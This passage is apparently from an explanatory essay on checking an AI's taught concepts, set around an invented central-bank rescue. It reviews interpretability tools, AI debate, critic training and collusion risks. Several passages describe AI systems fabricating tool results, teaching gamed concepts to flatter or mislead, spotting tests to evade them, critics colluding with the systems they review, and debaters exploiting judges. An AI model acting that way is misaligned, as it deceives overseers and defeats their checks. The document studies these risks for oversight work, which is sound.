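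Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word and had also learned not to write it. The oracles named the word in 17 to 65 percent of samples. Their stated confidence was not a useful signal; one oracle, for example, gave 100 percent for both a right answer and a wrong one. Repeating the question is a better guide. In twenty samples per question, that oracle gave the right answer 75 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent. Accuracy also rose, more than doubling in one case, when the oracle had to choose from a list of 20 words. The bank could list possible bases for the scores in the same way, but the true one might not be on the list.

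An oracle's answer can also contain ideas that come from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their oracles' made-up claims harder to recognise than the autoencoder's, because the question suggests something plausible to make up. An oracle asked whether the governor mattered might answer yes simply because the question mentions the governor.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the activations of a model hiding a secret word made it worse at reading that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model, before it had a secret, gave the exact word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding other words did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 percent. The word was still detectable inside the failing oracles, so they had apparently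 learned not to say it. The experiment covered five words and one small model, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Still, the bank would be wise to include an oracle trained on an earlier version of its AI.

### When more training makes the descriptions less useful

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions help with tasks that resemble real audits. For instance, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writer's text, so the descriptions revealed knowledge that it couldn't report directly. This advantage may not carry over to strong models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better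 from the text alone, which leaves less for the descriptions to add.

Researchers also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its internal activity as it made up the result contained phrases such as "mock license records". The tool that produced the descriptions raised a false alarm on only about 1 percent of honest transcripts.

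Every score improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the tool kept getting better at revealing secret words, but its ability to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed about level. Its descriptions became less informative about historical period and about how the model had solved a maths problem. The reconstructions were still improving, so anyone who judged the tool by reconstruction alone would have kept training it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, because training selects for reconstruction, facts that help rebuild the activations may displace facts useful to an auditor.

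Penalising false claims throughout training also had the side effect of making the tool's claims vaguer, which reduced its errors. For a notice about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary tool wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalised version described it only as probably being at a university. Applying the penalty for just the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little of this vagueness.

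### A false description can still reconstruct well

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction to the tool, considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. They imagine a description in which the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

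Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which is some evidence that the reconstruction depends on whether the claims are true. But removing false claims related to the text also did more damage than removing unrelated ones, and Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rewards claims that are close to the subject. They think a better test is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

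Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a few cases. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse and adjusted the activation to match. About half the time, the model then used a different word instead of "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house". This shows that the activation influenced the rhyme, which we couldn't learn from a reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld accept that such an edit establishes a causal link, but caution that it doesn't show whether the activation is a belief, a plan or just a tendency towards certain words.

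*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. Each comparison selected the description whose reconstruction was closest to the real activation. This method selected the description of the right activation over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it selected the true version only 60.2 percent of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

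Taken at face value, this result means a win has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (60.2 ÷ 39.8), which would raise the bank's confidence in a description from 80 to 86 percent. The test covered only one version of the tool and only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, which should be the easiest kind. The result is worrying for taught concepts because a gamed concept may differ from a sound one in a single detail. In the invented banking system, the misleading measure differed from the sound one in this way, so descriptions of the two would be nearly identical.

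### Predicting what an edit would change

A true explanation of behaviour should help people predict what the model would do if the situation changed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent look through a model's answers for anything odd, then edit the prompt repeatedly to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs called "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused it.

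The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Sometimes Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many labelled features. None of the three tools improved its predictions on 1,294 questions about Gemma. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied a second model, when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. Several of the researchers had helped build these tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

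The tools did affect individual predictions, but the misleading cases cancelled out the helpful ones. The autoencoder usually referred to both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but it explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools do well on models with planted faults because a planted secret stands out, appearing in the activations although nothing in the prompt mentions it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where the tools would be expected to find it anyway.

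They also question how much the autoencoder helps in generating hypotheses. They described the behaviour in four of Anthropic's case studies, including the rigged calculator, to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes. In each case, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

Asking the teacher to explain itself may not reveal how it works internally. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the predictions improved a great deal. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes equally well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

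The bank's staff can try the edits without any of these tools. If hidden fragility is again payments multiplied by the share that customers can't reroute, they can halve a firm's payments in the file and check that its score halves. They can also delete the governor's complaints about clearing firms and check that the score stays the same. If the score drops from 40 to 25, the AI was using something it hadn't taught them.

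Asking for a new rescue plan after each edit would be even more useful, because the concept is supposed to explain the plan. If the AI still wants to lend to the clearing firms when the file shows that customers could reroute every payment, hidden fragility is not why it chose them. Unlike a backtest, this check works on Friday's actual case because it needs only the AI's answers, not a known outcome. A deceptive AI might notice the edits and adjust its answers, so the staff should make them look like ordinary corrections and, as with consistency checks, use separate sessions.

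### A sincere teacher can be wrong

All these methods test whether the AI believes what it teaches, or at least uses it. Even a perfect reading of the AI's internal activity would not show whether the concept is correct.

| Origin of the measure | Does the AI use it? | Is it correct? | Result of a perfect internal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound discovery, taught honestly | Yes | Yes | Pass |
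| The best of a thousand formulas, taught in good faith | Yes | No | Pass |
| A measure taught to please the governor | No | No | Fail |
| A measure designed to mislead on Friday | No | No | Fail |

How much a pass should raise confidence therefore depends on where gamed concepts come from. Suppose 60 percent of them are honest mistakes and the rest come from flattery or deceit. A perfect check would pass all the honest mistakes and, say, 95 percent of sound concepts. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raise the bank's confidence in hidden fragility from 80 to 86 percent. If only 20 percent were honest mistakes, the ratio would be 4.75 and the confidence would rise to 95 percent. Existing tools are far from perfect, so the real gains would be smaller.

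A failed check doesn't prove that the concept is wrong. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance but teach students a reliable checklist that she no longer uses. The AI might likewise identify dangerous firms by a complicated pattern and teach a simpler formula that works. The bank would then have a good measure of fragility but still not know why the AI chose its plan.

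## Rival AI systems rewarded for refuting a claim

The central bank could reward a rival AI for refuting the measure of hidden fragility, instead of examining the AI that teaches it. The rival would earn the reward whether a fault came from deceit, flattery or an honest mistake. The bank's staff would then have to judge an argument between two systems that may both know more than the staff do.

### How debate is meant to work

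*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information, and only one can win. Each agent learns by debating a copy of itself. The judge's verdicts determine the training reward, so after training people can use the agents' answers without holding a debate every time.

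The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to know very little about either place. If Bob had no reply, he would lose, and over many debates he would learn not to recommend places with a fatal drawback. Alice can't switch her recommendation to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

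The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and replies, and a debate follows a single branch. That branch is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both sides argued as well as they could. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can count the score and guess who is stronger without understanding the moves.

Such a debate could let a judge settle a question that is too large to check directly. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob says which, and Alice splits that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge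 who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can tell which half is wrong. In later tests with human debaters and judges, described in a reading from TYPE III AUDIO, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 steps, one of which is flawed, and neither debater knows which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if he has to challenge a single step, he will miss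 the flawed one 99 times out of 100.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Debaters therefore need to break the argument into parts and examine only a few, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

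Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a person can judge.

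In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a 99 percent probability of being correct. Those figures are consistent with one step always being wrong, so they don't support Alice's conclusion. To defend it, she has to show that a particular figure is too low. She can't do that reliably because she doesn't know where the error is either, so Bob wins without finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does.

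Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true and Alice needs every one, Bob can again give each one a probability of 99 percent. Each figure is only one point too low, an error too small for Alice to exploit, but together these errors defeat her argument. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. An argument that needs only 60 of 100 tests to succeed would qualify. If each test has a 99 percent chance of success, the expected number of failures is one, so the chance of 41 or more failures is at most 1 in 41.

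The protocol rejects any claim that lacks a stable argument, whether the claim is true or false. This is cautious, but the bank could lose a correct concept whose justification is a long chain of steps with no room for error. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem until three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

The theorem also assumes that the final human judgments are right, and it guarantees only that an honest Bob will win on average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else people would need to show before trusting a research AI trained this way. The system must have become good at debate, that skill must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and its work must be able to tolerate some errors. Friday's decision doesn't meet the last condition,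 because the bank makes it only once.

### Debates in front of people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements.

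Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 contested claims about Covid-19. Half of their 68 judges accepted mainstream science on Covid-19 and half were sceptical of it. The judges could question the AI systems, which could cite reference sources.

| Study | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
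| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Covid-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Covid-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved people's judgment in both studies, and a single adviser did not. The larger gain was from 41.3 to 57.6 percent accuracy, but judges would have reached about 50 percent by tossing a coin, so more than half of the rise could come from people giving up a mistaken belief without learning which statement was right. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 of 92 judges, so each has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Taken at face value, 57.6 percent accuracy gives a judge's verdict a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which would raise the bank's confidence in hidden fragility from 80 to 84 percent.

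Groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further, so the bank's panel might as well vote separately. The researchers also asked some judges a related question the debate had not covered, which is closer to how people use a taught concept. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

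In the Covid-19 experiment, when a lone adviser argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, they ended with the right answer only 49 percent of the time. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions with a lone adviser and 9 percent of debates. A second teacher therefore seems worth having, even if it mostly prevents harm. But in every debate, one side defended the truth, whereas the bank's two teachers might both be wrong.

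### When an AI is the judge

The bank might want an AI judge, because people can't read thousands of debates. In Carro and colleagues' study, weaker models acting as judges gained accuracy much less consistently than people did. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (possibly by chance) and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Rahman and colleagues had earlier found that AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 percent, better than their human judges. The two studies used different questions and models, so the results may not conflict.

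Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested whether debate gives a weak judge a better reward signal for training a stronger model. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They used five pairs of stronger and weaker models, on problems with known answers. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers that the solver defended without a critic.

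The critic helped in three of the five pairs. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference to the score. Those critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and they seemed to make the judge do less of its own checking. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, when it relied on the critic's objection without checking it.

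A single critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. On the programming problems, a second solver defending its own answer helped less than a critic did. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment measured the judge's verdicts but trained no model on them. Carro and colleagues cite two studies that did train on such verdicts. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to improve a model's mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models gamed the reward less with debate than with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

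Irving and colleagues' claim about lying concerns what debaters believe, but most experiments only assign one side a false answer. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), first identified which side four models consistently took on 145 moral and other contested questions. The models then debated both sides in front of an AI judge and won more often when defending their own view, which gives the claim some support. But when another model compared single arguments without knowing which view the debater held, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The bank's panel therefore shouldn't take a well-made argument as a sign of sincerity. A sincere teacher with a mistaken concept would also have the same advantage in debate as one with a sound concept.

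The study also found that when the models knew something about the judge, they often chose to defend the side the judge would probably favour, so the bank should keep the governor's dislike of clearing firms from both teachers. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a clear advantage. The bank could remove this advantage by having both teachers submit their statements at the same time.

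### Objections that a limited checker can confirm

In a debate between two fluent speakers, the judge still has to decide who is more convincing. The judge's job is easier if the critic has to produce a witness, a concrete item that confirms the objection, such as a counterexample, a failed test or a wrong line of algebra. A judge may need weeks to check a whole proof but only minutes to confirm that one line doesn't follow.

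Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a test for AI models around this idea. Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions, and each model tried to answer the other seven models' questions. A question counted only if its author's own answer had survived criticism from all the others. The author then either accepted a rival's answer or attacked it, and each attack had to make one of three claims:

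- The answer contains a specific error.
- The question is faulty, for example because it has two incompatible readings.
- The answer is too obscure to check in the time allowed, because it leaves out or fails to explain a crucial step.

After a short debate, a panel of uninvolved models voted on the attack. If the models disagreed, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided. They had to judge only the disputed point, which took them about 90 hours in total.

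The rule on obscurity is one answer to obfuscated arguments, since a teacher can't win by making an explanation impossible to check. The bank could adopt this rule and count any step its staff can't check by Thursday as a point against hidden fragility. This would also reject some sound concepts, as the rule on stable arguments does.

The resulting rankings agreed well with those from established mathematics contests. They hardly changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight models, made the final decisions in place of people. Confirming a specific error was evidently much easier than answering the questions.

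An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Marro and colleagues compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that the answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs, or 4.2 percent. At least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong, but no critic had shown it. This count would miss pairs in which both answers were wrong but agreed. The method also suits mathematics better than finance, where many faults can't be shown with evidence that people could check in an afternoon.

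### Training a critic without making it reject everything

Good critics need practice on false claims, which mathematicians can easily make by removing a condition from a true theorem and looking for a case where the conclusion now fails. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) produced about 575,000 candidate statements by removing conditions, though some are still true because the missing condition was never needed. Its system proposes a counterexample and writes a proof that it works, which the proof checker Lean verifies. On 1,058 problems that another model had translated from textbooks of counterexamples, the system solved 222 at the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best existing model tested.

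Training a model to refute claims can leave it unable to recognise true ones. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate correct counterexamples to false statements, then tested it on true theorems. Before the training, it had recognised 27 percent of them as true, partly because it often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Afterwards it recognised none, and invented a counterexample every time. Such a critic objects to sound and faulty claims alike, so its objections have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence against a claim.

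The researchers repaired the model with reinforcement learning, in which a program checked each proposed counterexample and gave a reward. They compared two ways of setting the reward:

| Critic's response to a false statement | With partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| An example that meets every condition but doesn't break the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
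| "There is no counterexample" | −0.20 | 0 |

The two critics found counterexamples at about the same rate, 49 percent when trained with partial credit and 46 percent without it. But the critic trained with partial credit recognised only 33 percent of true theorems, while the other recognised 66 percent. With partial credit, a failed objection earned more reward than no objection, so the critic kept objecting to theorems that were true.

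Li and colleagues also gave partial credit for proving that an example broke the condition they had removed, which raised the system's first-attempt success rate from about 43 to 49 percent. They measured how many counterexamples the system found, so a rise in false alarms on true statements could have gone unnoticed. Tests of any critic trained for the bank should therefore include plenty of sound concepts.

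### Five critics and one blind spot

Suppose one critic finds a given flaw 30 percent of the time. If five critics work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so together they find it 83 percent of the time. Now suppose that in half of all cases the critics share a blind spot and none of them can find the flaw. For each critic still to average 30 percent, it has to find 60 percent of the flaws in the other half. The chance that at least one of n critics finds the flaw is then:

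0.5 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ)

| Number of critics | Found if critics are independent | Found with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

The bank will never find more than half of the flaws by adding critics that share this blind spot, however many it adds. Adding one critic whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the original five works much better. If that critic also finds 30 percent of flaws, the total found rises from 49 to 65 percent.

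The bank can estimate the overlap by planting 100 flaws in old risk measures and giving the measures to two critics. If each critic finds 30 flaws, independent critics would have about 9 in common. Critics with the shared blind spot described above would have about 18 in common, because they would find flaws only in the same half. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the true blind spot could be larger.

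Using different models as judges may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, and looked at the judges who disagreed with the majority. When all seven were copies of one model, dissenters who were right gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed several models, dissenters who were right gave up their answer 11.1 percent of the time, and those who were wrong corrected theirs 27.8 percent of the time. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and could also make correlated errors of the kind that affect AI-written research.

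False alarms also affect how strongly the critics' silence supports a concept. Suppose each of the five critics independently objects to a sound concept 10 percent of the time. If the staff can't check the objections and treat any of them as a failure, only 59 percent of sound concepts will pass. If every objection must include a witness, the staff can throw out the false ones and all the sound concepts will pass. The table shows the likelihood ratio when no objection stands, and how confident the bank should then be in the concept if it started at 80 percent.

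| | Independent critics | Critics with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can throw out false alarms | 5.9 (96%) | 2.0 (89%) |
| Staff can't check objections | 3.5 (93%) | 1.2 (82%) |

Five critics are almost useless if they all miss the same problems and raise objections no one can check, even though each is still a 30 percent critic.

### Paying critics, and keeping them honest

If objections cost a critic nothing, it may as well make hundreds and hope that one succeeds. Marro and colleagues' rules allow a checker to reject an attack that contains too many separate claims, although no model tried this. A penalty works too. Suppose a critic earns one point for an objection that the staff confirm and loses c points for one they reject. Objecting pays only if its chance of success is greater than:

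c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty for a false alarm is one point, the critic should speak only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and cutting the penalty to a quarter of a point lowers that threshold to 20 percent. The bank would want a small penalty, because checking a false alarm takes a few hours and missing a real flaw could cost billions.

A critic rewarded only for confirmed flaws also gets nothing for examining a sound concept carefully, so if most concepts are sound, training may teach it not to examine them carefully. Planting flaws in some concepts would give the critic something to find and show the bank how often it finds them. The bank needs to know this before it can interpret a review that reports no flaws.

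Collusion is harder to rule out. Debate discourages it during training, because a debater that doesn't expose its opponent's lie loses the point, but Friday's debate isn't part of training. If the teacher and the critic are copies of one model whose goal is to get the clearing firms the money, the critic could raise a few minor faults and leave out the serious one. A critic could even catch every planted flaw if it can recognise them as tests. Using a different company's model, and not telling it which AI proposed the measure, would make coordination harder but not impossible.

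A confirmed witness doesn't require trust in the critic, as silence does. If a critic shows that the formula counts some payments twice, the staff can verify it whatever the critic's motives are. The central bank can therefore accept objections from people and systems it doesn't trust, including the two large banks that the plan leaves without help, which have the strongest reason to find a flaw in hidden fragility. Asking them is a serious risk, because news that the central bank might refuse to help them could start a run, but the staff could show them the formula without the plan.

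### What a refuter can show before Friday

Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, if the critic says the plan for Friday's loans will fail and the teacher says it will work, nobody can settle the matter in advance. The critic has to point to a flaw the staff can check now, such as an error in the arithmetic, a past crisis that the measure gets wrong, or a faulty assumption about how customers make payments.

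More analysis of old data may not be enough. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The agent looking for a connection reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The other agent's estimate was almost exactly zero.

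These findings conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's margin of error runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's data were consistent with the small effect but too imprecise to show it. Still, someone who read only one report would have formed a quite different impression from someone who read only the other.

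Fa and Culjak conclude that AI agents doing science should put falsification first. Every result should come with a serious attempt to refute it, and reviewers should use their own agents to try again. Few scientists did this consistently when each extra check took weeks, but an agent that can produce an analysis quickly can produce refutations just as quickly. They add that critics working on existing data can't replace new experiments, since only new measurements can rule out explanations that fit all the existing data. The small loan on Wednesday, suggested earlier as a check on the simulator, would be such an experiment.

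A rival teacher can help the bank choose the experiment. The staff would ask it for a measure that is about as simple as hidden fragility, matches it on every past crisis, and recommends a different plan for Friday. For example, if hidden fragility counted only customers with no second account, the rival could propose counting everyone who can't reroute their payments, as in the invented banking system described earlier. Both measures would fit the past data equally well, but in the cyberattack the first points to the clearing firm and the second to the large bank.

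The rival has shown that the original measure's record doesn't support the plan, though not that the measure is wrong. The staff can confirm this by calculating both measures for the old cases. The rival has also given them a question to investigate, which is whether more than 20 percent of the large bank's customers can't reroute their payments. If so, with the figures in that example, the large bank becomes the more dangerous of the two. The staff could ring a sample of its customers on Wednesday to find out.

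With enough freedom, a rival teacher could probably invent a measure that fits the past and supports any recommendation, much as the two agents did with vitamin D. The staff should therefore give weight only to rival measures that are as simple as the original and differ from it for a reason the staff can investigate. They also shouldn't adopt a rival measure just because it won the argument, since the same pressure to win could have produced a second gamed concept.
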